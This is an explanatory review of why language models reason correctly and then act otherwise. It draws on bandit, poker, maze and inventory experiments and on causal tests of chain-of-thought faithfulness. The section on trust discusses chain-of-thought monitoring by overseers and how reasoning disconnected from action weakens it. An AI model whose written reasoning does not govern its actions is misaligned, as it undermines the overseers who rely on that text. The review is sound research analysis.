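# Why Language Models Reason Correctly and Then Act Otherwise: Unfaithful Reasoning or Failed Action Selection

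## The question and the terms it needs

A language model shows a knowing-doing gap when it has the information or reasoning needed for the right action but takes a different one. The gap appears in games, navigation tasks and simple gambling problems. It is most puzzling when the model writes out the right reasoning just before acting differently. Either the written reasoning didn't influence the choice, or its influence was too weak to change the outcome.

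*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of a model acting against its own calculations. Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, was asked to choose among coloured buttons that give random rewards. It was told to follow a standard algorithm, which scores every button and presses the one with the highest score. It had pressed blue four times and green seven. The model wrote down the algorithm, scored blue at 1.17 and green at 1.47, and noted that every other button scored infinity because it had not been tried. The algorithm therefore required it to press an untried button next. Instead, the model wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green. It wrote that the untried buttons were a priority for exploration, but that green's score was "high enough to warrant another try".

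### Agents, rationales and bandits

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write, it draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop with an environment. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. The agent consists of the model and a "harness", the ordinary code that builds the prompt, reads the output and carries out the action. In the button experiment, the harness puts the record of past presses into the prompt, searches the model's output for the pattern "ACTION=" and takes the last match as the press. The action therefore depends on which text the harness extracts from the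 output, and the harness can extract the wrong text.

The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer or action. A "rationale" is the chain of thought for one decision. Reasoning is faithful when it reflects what determined the answer or action. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning does not necessarily cause the answer just because the model writes it first.

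The button task is an example of a multi-armed bandit, a classic problem named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Each arm gives a random reward around a fixed average that the player does not know. The player has a limited number of pulls (50 in the button experiment) and wants the largest total reward. Every pull earns a reward and gives some information about the arm, but the pull that gives the most useful information may not be the one expected to earn the most. Exploration means pulling an arm to learn about it. The greedy action is to pull the arm that looks best among those already tried. This is usually right late in the game, when every arm has been tried enough to give a fair estimate of its average. Early on it can be a mistake, because a player who settles on an arm that averages 0.5 will never find out that an untried arm averages 0.9.

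The algorithm in the specimen, UCB (upper confidence bound), deals with this by adding a bonus for ignorance. The score of an arm is

average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of pulls so far and n the number of pulls of that arm. The bonus shrinks as n grows and is infinite when n is zero, so the algorithm tries everything once before it compares anything. (Gemma's arithmetic was loose: the formula gives about 1.58 for blue and 1.62 for green. The slip is harmless, because no finite score beats an infinite one.) This is what makes bandits so convenient for studying the gap. The action that UCB prescribes follows from the record by calculation, so a researcher can mark the rationale and the action separately. Schmied and colleagues did this over many decisions, and found 87% of the rationales correct, with the greedy action following 58% of the correct ones.

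### Where the phrase comes from

Two studies of game play introduced the phrase "knowing-doing gap" to the language-model literature at the end of 2024. One of them, *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024), tested models on six game environments, the hardest of which was NetHack, an unforgiving dungeon game. Models often walked out of the dungeon shortly after the start, which ends the game at once. When asked about this in a separate conversation, the same models correctly answered that leaving would be fatal. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, which it described as very dangerous when asked. Some models died of overeating even with a warning against it in the prompt.

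Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2024) used the phrase a few weeks later in *LMAct*. Their chess example follows the same pattern. The models of the day had detailed expert knowledge of the game when questioned in plain language, but they lost most of their games to the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess program. Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues wrote that the models lacked "know-how", a term they took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle.

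In both studies, the evidence that the model had the relevant knowledge came from outside the decision. Paglieri and colleagues asked their questions in a separate thread, and Ruoss and colleagues discarded any reasoning text before reading the move. A model that can answer a question about rotten food may never have used that fact while playing. If so, its failure to act on the fact is not very puzzling, because the knowledge played no part in the choice. The bandit case is harder to explain this way, because the model writes out the knowledge just before it acts.

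Usage has since widened. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) finds that the gap is the largest source of error for every strong system it tests, but that it "is not one phenomenon". Depending on the system and the situation, the model fails to combine facts it has, follows an irrelevant cue, or picks the wrong next sub-goal. The name therefore describes a symptom, and the cause has to be established case by case.

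### The decision as a chain

It helps to draw a single decision as a chain of four items:

X (prompt) → Z (rationale) → C (stated conclusion) → A (action)

with a second arrow that runs directly from X to A. In the specimen, X holds the instructions and the eleven past presses with their rewards, Z holds the scores, C is the sentence that names green, and A is the press.

The second arrow exists because the network computes the token that names the action from the whole prompt as well as everything it has written since, so the prompt can affect the action without going through the reasoning. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, use a shorter diagram with only instruction, reasoning and answer. They note that the architecture permits every forward arrow, but a model may use only some of them on a given task. If it uses only the chain from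 instruction to reasoning to answer, the reasoning alone determines the answer. In the pattern they call "common cause", the instruction produces both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning does not affect the answer. In a "full connection", the instruction affects the answer both directly and through the reasoning. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) calls the strength of the second arrow the direct effect, meaning how much a change in the prompt changes the answer other than through the reasoning.

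Some recent models have a long thinking stage before the explanation they show to the user. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) treats that stage as a separate variable, but for most purposes it can count as part of Z, since it is also text the model writes before its decision.

The diagram includes C separately, following *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), a study of poker-playing agents. A model can reason well and announce the wrong decision, or announce the right decision and do something else, and a diagram without C wouldn't show the difference between these failures. In the specimen, the press agrees with the announcement, so the break lies between Z and C. Its location doesn't explain why it occurred. A long run of decent rewards from green could have influenced the announcement as easily as it could influence a press, so a complete diagram would also have an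 arrow from X to C.

### Writing the rationale for the model

Whether Z affects A is a causal question, and the standard notation for it comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. P(A | X, Z=z) is the probability of each action, given the prompt, when the model itself wrote the rationale z. P(A | X, do(Z=z)) is the probability of each action after an intervention, marked by "do", in which an experimenter replaces the model's rationale with z and leaves the prompt unchanged.

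A model's reasoning can match its actions without causing them. Over many bandit games, rationales that favour green would coincide with presses of green even if the reasoning had no effect on the presses, because a good record for green produces both. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) argues that, for robots and other agents that move through space, comparing models trained with and without written reasoning cannot tell us whether the reasoning causes the decisions or merely accompanies them. Experimenters can test for causation by altering the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a simple way to do this, in which experimenters place a hint at the start of the model's thinking and the model carries on as though the words were its own. The query is identical with and without the hint, so any systematic change in the answer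 comes from the inserted text.

When a language model's complete prompt is held fixed, the two probabilities are equal for any rationale the model might have written itself, because the network computes the next token from the text alone, regardless of who wrote it. Supplying the rationale still lets the experimenter test arguments the model rarely produces. For example, the model may almost never argue for a button it has been avoiding, but the experimenter can write that argument and see what the model does next.

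The first of the two main explanations is that the reasoning is disconnected from the action, which means that P(A | X, do(Z=z)) is the same for every z, so changing the reasoning text doesn't change how likely the action is. The second is an action-selection failure, in which the probability varies with z but the model still chooses a different action from the one z supports.

Suppose a model has to choose between a familiar green button and an untried yellow one, and an argument for one of them is inserted into its reasoning (the numbers here are invented). If the model's reasoning is disconnected from its choice, it might press yellow 10% of the time whichever button the argument favors. A model with an action-selection failure might press yellow 5% of the time after the argument for green and 35% of the time after the argument for yellow. The argument affects this model's choice, but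 even after the argument for yellow, it still presses green 65% of the time. Without an inserted argument, either model could argue for yellow and then press green, so a transcript of that would not show which problem the model had.

Researchers cannot prove "the same for every z" by testing a finite set of inserted texts, though they can refute it with one text that reliably shifts the action. In practice they use a weaker, statistical version. Bao and colleagues, for instance, treat the arrow from reasoning to answer as missing when their changes to the reasoning make no significant difference to accuracy.

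### Five explanations to separate

Suppose a researcher's records show a correct rationale followed by the wrong action. There are five candidate explanations.

- In post-hoc rationalisation, something else had already fixed the choice, and the model wrote reasoning to support it.
- In disconnected reasoning, the content of the rationale makes no difference to the action.
- In an action-selection failure, the rationale does influence the action, but too weakly to make the model take the action it supports.
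- In an invalid conclusion, the model states correct premises and then draws a decision that does not follow from them.
- In an error of measurement, the model acted in line with its reasoning, and the researcher's instrument misread the reasoning, the conclusion or the action.

Post-hoc rationalisation and disconnected text are easy to confuse. Post-hoc rationalisation serves to defend a choice the model has already made. Disconnected text has no effect on the action, but it may favour any action, including one the model does not take.

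Wang's poker logs contain a clear example of an invalid conclusion. The agent estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the break-even chance at 16.7%. It then restated its rule, which was to raise whenever its chance of winning exceeded the break-even chance by more than five percentage points. The rule called for a raise, but the agent announced a call, saying the hand was only marginally strong.

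Wang also shows how measurement errors arise. A model reasoning in prose will mention several moves, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger". A program that extracts the conclusion from this text can pick a move the model only considered, and the log will then record a contradiction between reasoning and action that never occurred. No single test separates all five explanations, so a diagnosis has to combine several tests.

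### Why the answer matters

Faults that look alike may need different repairs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. Its agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze. A bad move might mean that the agent is wrong about the maze, favours the wrong outcome, or gets both right and still moves badly. In three cases described in the paper, the model walked into a wall in a direction that it correctly reported as blocked when asked.

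The five explanations also call for different repairs. If the reasoning is disconnected from the action, better reasoning prompts and longer thinking will improve the text without changing the actions. If action selection is failing, the text already favors the right action, and the repair is to give the text more weight or to weaken the pull of whatever has been rewarded so far. If the conclusion is invalid, the step from premises to decision needs work. If the mismatch is a measurement error, the parser needs to be fixed rather than the model.

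The other reason is trust. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes reasoning in human language as a rare opportunity for safety, because an overseer can read it for signs of bad intent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that a second language model now commonly reviews an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. They also find that many of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening.

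How much an overseer can learn from the text depends on which explanation holds. If the reasoning is disconnected from the action, it predicts the action only to the extent that the prompt happens to make the two match. In an action-selection failure, the reasoning does influence the action, so it is evidence of what the agent will do, but a sound argument doesn't guarantee a sound action. An invalid conclusion is the easiest of these failures to catch because the agent states the wrong decision before carrying it out, and an overseer who reads that far can still step in.

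## The bandit experiment that measured the gap

Schmied and colleagues measured the gap by grading the reasoning and the action separately at every step of a game. They ran Gemma2 27B on 64 button bandits of 50 steps each, for 3,200 decisions in total. They prompted the model to write down the UCB algorithm, compute a score for every button (approximately, if necessary) and choose according to the scores.

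The model could write up to 2,048 tokens at each step, eight times the paper's usual limit, because the calculation is long. Schmied and colleagues used only the largest of their three Gemma models for this test because the 2B and 9B models (2 and 9 billion parameters) had trouble computing the scores and putting them where a program could find them.

### Marking the reasoning and the press

The model had to put its scores between a pair of tags. Schmied and colleagues extracted them, recomputed the true scores from the same record, and counted the rationale as correct if the same button scored highest in both sets, even if the model's scores were somewhat wrong. They chose this lenient rule because the model was poor at logarithms and square roots but usually came close enough.

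They then sorted the presses into three classes. A press was "optimal" if the button had the highest UCB score of all, "greedy" if it was not optimal but had the highest score among the buttons tried so far, and "other" if it was neither.

The results, as percentages of all decisions, were these:

| Rationale | Greedy press | Optimal press | Other press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 90.3 |
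| Incorrect | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

The paper gives two different figures for how often a greedy press followed a correct rationale: 58% in the main text, as already quoted, and 64% in the introduction. Both figures appear in the first version, from April 2025, and in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026. The introduction is right. All six cells add up to 100 (with rounding), so 58.1% is the share of all decisions that had both a correct rationale and a greedy press. Dividing it by the 90.3% of decisions that had a correct rationale gives 64%. The same calculation gives 24% for the optimal press, where the main text has 21%. The share of correct rationales is itself uncertain by a few points (87% in the main text, 89% in an appendix and 90% from the cells), but nothing important depends on that.

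"Knowing", in this experiment, means that the right button has the highest computed score, not that the model concluded it should press that button. When Gemma scored the untried buttons at infinity but named and pressed green, the rationale counted as correct and the press as greedy. The 64% therefore includes both cases where the model acted on a wrong conclusion and cases where it reached the right conclusion but ignored it. Separating the two would require grading the stated conclusion, which this experiment didn't do.

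The harness is another possible source of error. When it finds no valid button in the output, it presses one at random, and a random press after a correct rationale would look like a failure to act on that rationale. This is unlikely to matter much, because in the paper's ordinary games with 10 buttons, Gemma2 27B produced no unreadable actions when it reasoned first, and the worst of the models tested produced 3.19%. Those counts come from different runs. However, random presses would also be spread across all the buttons, and the presses in the table are concentrated on one.

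### One step worked through

The paper's UCB formula is the one given earlier, but with an adjustable bonus, α √(ln t / n). The example below follows Gemma's version, which sets α to √2.

In an invented game with four buttons, a player has made 11 presses, 6 of them on red. The natural logarithm of 11 is 2.398, so red's bonus is √(2 × 2.398 / 6), or about 0.89.

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | UCB score |
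|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.69 |
| Blue | 3 | 0.40 | 1.26 | 1.66 |
| Green | 2 | 0.10 | 1.55 | 1.65 |
| Yellow | 0 | none yet | ∞ | ∞ |

Yellow is untried, so its score is infinite. Pressing yellow is therefore optimal, pressing red is greedy, and pressing blue or green is "other". α affects only the ranking of the tried buttons. With α = 2, green would rank above red, but yellow would still rank first.

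Suppose the player presses yellow and earns 0.30. Yellow's score becomes 0.30 + √(2 ln 12 / 1), or 2.53, while red's rises to 1.71. The player has now tried every button, so yellow has the highest score both overall and among the tried buttons. Pressing yellow again would count as optimal, while pressing red would count as "other", even though red has the best average and most people would call it the greedy choice.

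### What the greedy figure counts

From this point on, no press can count as greedy, because a greedy press is by definition possible only while some button remains untried. If the player has already tried the button with the highest score, that button is also the highest among the tried buttons, so pressing it counts as optimal.

Every press counted in the 58% (or 64%) passed over a button that Gemma had never tried, so the figure is narrower than a general rate of failure to act on calculations. It doesn't measure whether Gemma follows its own scores when it chooses between buttons it has already tried. Any failures of that kind are in the "other" column, mixed with presses that went wrong for different reasons.

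It also means that one omission can be counted many times. Suppose a player with five buttons tries four of them in the first four steps and then presses the best of those four until the game ends. That player is greedy on 46 of 50 steps, or 92%. If the player had tried the fifth button at step five, the greedy share would have been zero, whatever happened afterwards. Many of the roughly 1,860 greedy presses that followed correct rationales must therefore be repeats of the same omission within a game, not independent failures.

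The test for "knowing" was also easier to pass than it looks. While a button remains untried, the model only has to give it a score of infinity, and errors in the other scores don't matter. Greedy presses make up 65% of all decisions, so at least 65% of decisions were this easy. In most of the cases counted as knowledge, the model only had to recognize that some button hadn't been pressed yet.

If anything, the failure is more striking because following the algorithm at these steps takes no arithmetic. Among steps with a correct rationale and an untried button still available, the greedy share must be at least 64%, since the other steps contain no greedy presses.

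The paper doesn't say how the program marked choices when several buttons tied at infinity, as happens early in a game. If the program accepted only one of the tied buttons as optimal, it counted some genuine exploration as "other".

### What the other results suggest about the cause

In the first table, the model pressed the optimal button after 24% of correct rationales but only 6% of incorrect ones. This is weak evidence that the reasoning influenced the choice. The 6% is based on about 20 decisions, and some situations may make both the scoring and the choice easier. Part of the difference is also built in, because once the model has tried every button, a press that faithfully follows a wrong ranking will miss the optimal one.

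In preliminary experiments, Schmied and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the model had misunderstood how strictly to follow the algorithm. They explicitly told the model to choose untried buttons first and said that a button with an infinite score is strictly better than the others and should always be preferred. They report similar findings across these prompts but give no separate figures.

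Games in which the prompt didn't mention UCB are more informative. In those games, Schmied and colleagues measured coverage, the share of buttons the model pressed at least once. Without written reasoning, all three Gemma models pressed about 25% of the 10 buttons. When the prompt asked for short step-by-step thinking, coverage rose to 40% for the 2B model and 65% for the other two. Reasoning also raised coverage considerably in the Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families.

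The model clearly acts differently when it writes something first, which counts against the simplest picture, in which it would have pressed the same buttons with or without the text. But its reasoning could still be disconnected from its actions in the stricter sense. The two conditions also differ in their instructions and in the amount of text, so the comparison can't show that the content of the argument matters.

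Even with reasoning, coverage levelled off after about ten steps, and doubling the length of the game to 100 steps didn't restart exploration. Replacing the coloured buttons with numbered arms raised the 27B model's coverage of 10 arms from 65% to almost 90%. The UCB formula doesn't depend on what an arm is called, so the wording of the prompt must be affecting the choice in some other way.

In another variation, the harness had the agent try every button once before the model chose freely. This "try-all" rule greatly reduced regret, the reward a player loses by not always pressing the best button. In the April 2025 version of their paper, Schmied and colleagues report that the 27B model then almost matched UCB. They conclude that models choose well when they have enough information but are bad at gathering it.

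That fits the definition of the greedy press, which also places the problem at the untried buttons, but it doesn't show that the model starts to follow UCB scores once it has tried every button. A player who has seen one reward from each button can do quite well over 50 steps by favouring the best average, without UCB's bonus for uncertainty. These results could come from an action-selection failure, in which the rewards already recorded outweigh a sound argument for exploring, or from a habit of drawing invalid conclusions whenever an untried button is involved.

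### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues next trained the models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned more reward. The 2B and 9B models played games from a pool of 512 bandits, wrote their own rationales, and received the reward from the button they chose, with a penalty of 5 if the harness couldn't read an action. Training ran for 30,000 updates.

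The 2B model explored more after training. Its coverage of 10 buttons fell at first but ended about 12 percentage points higher than it started. Training also weakened the model's habit, mostly absent in the 27B model, of copying whichever button appeared most often in the record. When the record repeated one button up to ten times, the share of presses that went to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%. Adding a reward of 1 for pressing an untried button raised coverage further, from 50% to 70%.

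According to the main text, regret fell for both models, but according to an appendix, the untrained 9B model did better than the trained one in the main comparison. Schmied and colleagues suggest that 50 steps may be too few for the extra exploration to make up for the reward it loses. In noughts and crosses, training raised the 2B model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1.

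Schmied and colleagues write in the abstract of their conference paper that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they don't test this directly. They measured the gap on the 27B model and trained the other two, and they don't report repeating the marked UCB test on a trained model. Their evidence for the narrowing is higher coverage and lower regret. Either could improve because the model learned to argue for exploration more often, even if its presses matched its arguments no better than before. Since the training rewards the text and the press together, these results can't show which of the two improved.

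Training worked better with written reasoning. Without it, the trained 2B model barely performed as well as the untrained version did with it. Training the 2B model with 512 tokens per step instead of 256 brought it up to the level of the trained 9B model.

But a 2B model can learn to explore properly without writing out its reasoning, as long as the training data show it what to press. Schmied and colleagues also trained the model to imitate UCB on 32,000 recorded games, once with the calculations written out and once with only the presses. Both versions ended up with about the same regret as UCB itself. The untrained model's failure to try new buttons must therefore have some cause other than a need for written calculations.

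### The same test on a smaller model

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, did run the UCB test on a model before and after training. Their agent answers questions about scientific papers, and they trained it to draft a plan and then follow it, to try to close the knowing-doing gap. They tested this on three-button bandits, again in 64 games of 50 steps.

The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced a correct rationale in only 13.7% of decisions and took the optimal action in 41.6% of those. The trained agent, PaperGuide-7B, produced a correct rationale in 16.5% of decisions and took the optimal action in 50.3% of those. Wang and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the gap has shrunk.

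The low share of correct rationales makes the result hard to interpret. With three buttons, guessing the top score would be right about a third of the time, so 13.7% is much worse than guessing, and something other than poor arithmetic is probably involved. The prompt supplied the formula but had no rule for a button with no presses, where the formula divides by zero. It also specified the size of the bonus only as "a positive exploration coefficient", so a model could apply the formula correctly and still rank the buttons differently from the marker. A random press would also match the right button about a third of the time, and the model's 41.6% isn't far above that. Gemma mostly worked out the right score but didn't act on it, whereas this model rarely worked out the right score.

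*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what the same smaller Qwen model does when it is given correct scores. The model had to hand arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly 60% and 40% of the time, and find out which was better. It was counted as stuck if it chose the worse agent in most of the last ten rounds. This happened in 50% of runs with an ordinary prompt and in 23.3% when the prompt included the UCB formula. It never happened when an external calculator worked out the scores and the model only had to choose. In that setup, the model's regret was almost the same as that of the algorithm acting alone (9.9 against 9.8).

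On this task, then, this model acts on correct scores when it has them, but has trouble calculating them. That is good evidence against a general inability to act on a calculation. It doesn't settle the case of Gemma, which overlooked infinite scores it had written itself. This test has only two options, so the player has tried both after two rounds, and nearly all of the test involves choosing between options with a track record. The scores also came from a calculator, and a model may treat a number it receives differently from one it has just produced.

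### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published the marked UCB test on a frontier model, so the closest evidence comes from other tasks. Choi and colleagues also ran a version of their delegation game on GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both tended to settle on one agent, sometimes the worse one, within a few rounds and stay with it, although GPT-5 explored more than the other models. But they recorded only the choices, and a model that explores too little may be following its own reasoning.

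*Semantic Bandits* (2026) contains a clear example of a greedy action without a knowing-doing gap. In a game with deliberately misleading option names, a version of Google's Gemini had to recommend shirts to a customer in a cold climate. The tank top would have scored 75, but the model had never tried it. In its reasoning, the model described the tank top as "objectively the worst choice" for the cold and a poor candidate for exploration, and it picked a T-shirt that had been scoring 50. The choice was greedy and earned less reward, but it matched the model's reasoning. This single transcript doesn't show how often Gemini behaves this way, but it does show why counting greedy actions without also assessing the reasoning can't measure the gap.

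*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) graded the reasoning of four more recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5. Each model managed an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks in 50 different scenarios. It had to infer hidden problems, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, from noisy weekly reports. It also had to give written reasons for each weekly order, and Deb and Krishnan graded whether those reasons named the hidden problem.

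All four models named 84–88% of the problems, typically within a week of the start, but their scores differed widely. On a scale where 0 is a simple ordering rule that ignores the warning signs and 1 is a strong statistical policy using the same reports as the model, they ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. Two models did worse than the simple rule, even though they named the problems slightly faster than the other two. In the scenarios with long-lasting trouble, the importer still ended 34–43% of correctly diagnosed weeks out of stock.

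These figures suggest that newer models can also understand a situation and handle it badly, but "knowing" is defined more loosely here than in the bandit test. A model that correctly reports a congested port hasn't yet worked out how much to order, so a bad order needn't contradict anything it wrote. Deb and Krishnan also point out that the weeks bad enough to notice are the most likely to cause shortages. Sea freight took three weeks and even air freight arrived only the week after, so some shortages were probably unavoidable by the time the model named the cause. The two models with the worst overall results ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed. Their records suggest that they spent more on preventing shortages than it was worth.

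## From reasoning to stated conclusion to action

A model that reasons correctly can still go wrong in moving from its reasoning to a stated conclusion (Z to C in the diagram) or from that conclusion to an action (C to A). Wang measured these two steps separately in poker games and found that the second hardly ever fails.

### The poker experiment

In Texas Hold'em, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with everyone else. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise (bet more). A player facing no bet can check (pass without betting).

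Two numbers guide the choice. Equity is the player's chance of winning the hand. The pot odds are the chance of winning at which a call breaks even:

amount to call / (pot + amount to call).

In one sample prompt, the pot holds 15 chips and a call costs 10, so the pot odds are 10/25, or 0.40. Calling makes money in the long run only if the player wins more than 40% of the time.

Wang's simulator estimated the equity at each decision from 500 random simulations and used it to set a reference action. That action was to fold if the equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise. At pot odds of 0.40, for example, a player should fold with an equity of 0.35, call with 0.43 and raise with 0.50.

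The three models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which its developer trained to reason at length before answering. Each model played 200 hands against copies of itself at a four-seat table, with a different prompt for each seat. One prompt asked for the action alone, one imposed a playing style, and one supplied the rule. The fourth asked the model to think step by step and then write its conclusion on a separate line, such as "DECISION: call". The action came last, in a fixed format the simulator could read.

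In a separate diagnostic run, the model in each seat had to write four labelled lines before acting: the equity, the pot odds, the rule and the decision. Wang could then check whether the decision was consistent with the model's own numbers and whether the action matched the decision.

### How a parser creates contradictions

Wang tried two ways of finding out what the model had concluded. One program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one it found. The other read the decision line. They gave very different pictures of how often the conclusion and the action disagreed:

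| Model | Disagreement, from phrases in the text | Disagreement, from the decision line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few phrases to measure | 1.4% |

Suppose a model writes, "I should raise here. If the next player raises again, it would be best to fold." It then raises. The phrase parser records the last match, "fold," as the conclusion and logs a contradiction, although the raise matches the model's stated conclusion. The parser also found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Gemini's.

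The Gemini figures are better for comparison because their confidence intervals are consistent with a single set of about 450 responses. Haiku's intervals imply roughly 190 readable phrases and 1,900 decision lines, so its two rates probably come from different sets of responses.

Some of the contradictions that the phrase parser found may still be real. If the prose supports a raise but the decision line reads "call" and the model calls, the second method records agreement, while the phrase parser correctly flags a contradiction. Someone would have to read the flagged responses to find out how many are like this. The decision lines show that models carry out the decisions they formally announce, but the preceding prose may have supported different ones.

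It also makes the last step very easy, because the action comes straight after the decision line and the model only has to repeat a word it has just written. An agent that announces a plan and acts on it many steps later has more chances to depart from it. DeepSeek-Reasoner's figure is also incomplete, since 38% of its responses contained no decision line. But the maze agent that Okcu and colleagues studied gave a similar result. The forced answer at the end of its reasoning matched the executed action in all 1,276 decisions.

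Similar measurement problems occur outside poker. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning traces, all from cases where a hint had influenced the model. The classifiers counted between 69.7% and 82.6% of the traces as faithful, and some models ranked differently depending on the classifier. One of the three was a pattern search that accepted any reference to the hint. As in poker, a program can easily detect a word but not its role in the argument.

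### Correct numbers, wrong decision

The diagnostic run shows what happens one step earlier. Haiku made 2,032 decisions, of which 1,928 had readable labels. It matched the reference action in 62.1% of them, leaving 731 errors. In 653 of those errors, all four lines were readable, and Wang sorted them into three groups:

- In 37.8%, the model's equity estimate was off by more than 0.15.
- In 33.4%, the estimate was plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision didn't follow from them.
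- In the remaining 28.8%, the hand was close to a threshold.

The middle group, invalid conclusions, contains 218 decisions, or about 11% of all readable ones. An earlier version of the paper put their share of errors at 65%, but the current version replaces that figure. Invalid conclusions are one common source of error among several. They are much rarer in DeepSeek-Reasoner, where they account for only 8% of the interpretable errors.

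The poker hand from the introduction belongs to this group. The model called, although its own equity estimate of 0.42 was almost twice the 0.217 that the rule required for a raise. Its stated reason was that the hand was marginal against several opponents. An equity estimate should already account for those opponents, so this reasoning counts them twice.

All but one of the 218 invalid conclusions were too passive. In these, the model concluded that it should call, check or fold when the rule required a raise. Wang argues that a model unable to compare two numbers would make mistakes in both directions, so something must be biasing this one towards caution.

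The one-sidedness of the mistakes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule produces some of it. Raising is the most aggressive move available, so when the rule requires a raise, any mistake is passive. The rule requires a raise very often, because when there is nothing to call, the formula sets the pot odds to zero and any equity above 0.05 is enough to raise. A model that deviated from the rule at random in these situations would also look cautious.

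In the misses, the model's stated equity exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average, and by more than 0.10 in 72% of cases. Errors in comparing two close numbers would mostly occur near the threshold, so they probably don't explain most of the misses.

An additional experiment gives the best evidence that Haiku could apply the rule. Wang told the model in two of the four seats to apply it mechanically, without adding remarks about the quality of the hand, and to raise whenever the numbers justified it. Invalid conclusions fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. At least half of the failures were therefore not caused by an inability to compare the numbers. Of the remaining failures, 96.4% were still passive.

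### How far the poker result goes

The reference action comes from a rule of thumb, since nobody can compute perfect play for a game this large with several players. Wang replies that the breakdown of errors doesn't depend on the reference, because it compares the model's decision with the model's own numbers. This is true of each individual invalid conclusion, but the percentages do depend on the reference. The breakdown covers only decisions that differed from the reference action, and the test for a plausible estimate uses the simulator's equity. A decision with a bad estimate counts as an input error even if the model also broke the rule.

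A more serious problem is that when Haiku "stated the correct rule", it was copying the rule word for word from the format the prompt gave it to fill in. Haiku may not have treated the rule as the right way to play. Raising with almost any hand whenever nobody has bet is not good poker, and Haiku may have learned this from its training data. Some of the invalid conclusions could then be reasonable poker decisions that ignored an instruction. They are still invalid inferences from the text, which is what matters to someone trying to predict the action from the reasoning.

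The labelled lines may also change the behaviour they are meant to record, as Wang acknowledges. They reduce the reasoning to two numbers and a rule, and they force the model to state a decision when it might otherwise have kept reasoning. The diagnostic covers only two models, which differ sharply, so it provides little evidence of how common invalid conclusions are in general.

### Poker traces marked by another model

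Other researchers report larger or more widespread mismatches between reasoning and output. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that seems to happen at the last step. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, held a three and a ten, reasoned that the hand was weak and that folding was optimal, and then raised. If the model stated folding as its conclusion, this is the failure that Wang almost never found.

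To measure how common such mismatches are, Dai and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score the agreement between reasoning and action from 0 to 2. They sampled 20 traces per model in two simplified forms of poker. The averages ran from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.88 for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. An average of 1.85 over 20 traces, for example, could come from three partial mismatches, or from one outright contradiction and one partial mismatch, and two or three cases are too few to estimate a rate.

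The judge had to decide whether the reasoning logically implied the action. There was no separate decision line to check, so it had to infer what the model should have concluded. A model that argued for a fold, announced a raise and raised would lose points in the same way as one that announced a fold and raised. The scores therefore don't distinguish a mismatch between reasoning and stated conclusion from one between stated conclusion and action. Dai and colleagues tested the judge on 20 professional-style traces, and all of them received full marks. This shows that the judge recognises clean reasoning, but the harder cases are traces where a model weighs several moves before choosing.

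To fix this, they connected the model to a poker solver, which supplies a recommended action and the relevant probabilities. With the solver, agreement rose to about 1.9. Because the recommended action is already in its text, the model has much less to work out, so this tests whether it can use an answer rather than derive one.

### Mentioning the right treatment

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer care, most drawn from treatment guidelines and the rest from published case reports. In 3.1–9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning contained the correct next step but the final answer wasn't fully correct. The paper describes these as failures of decision rather than gaps in knowledge.

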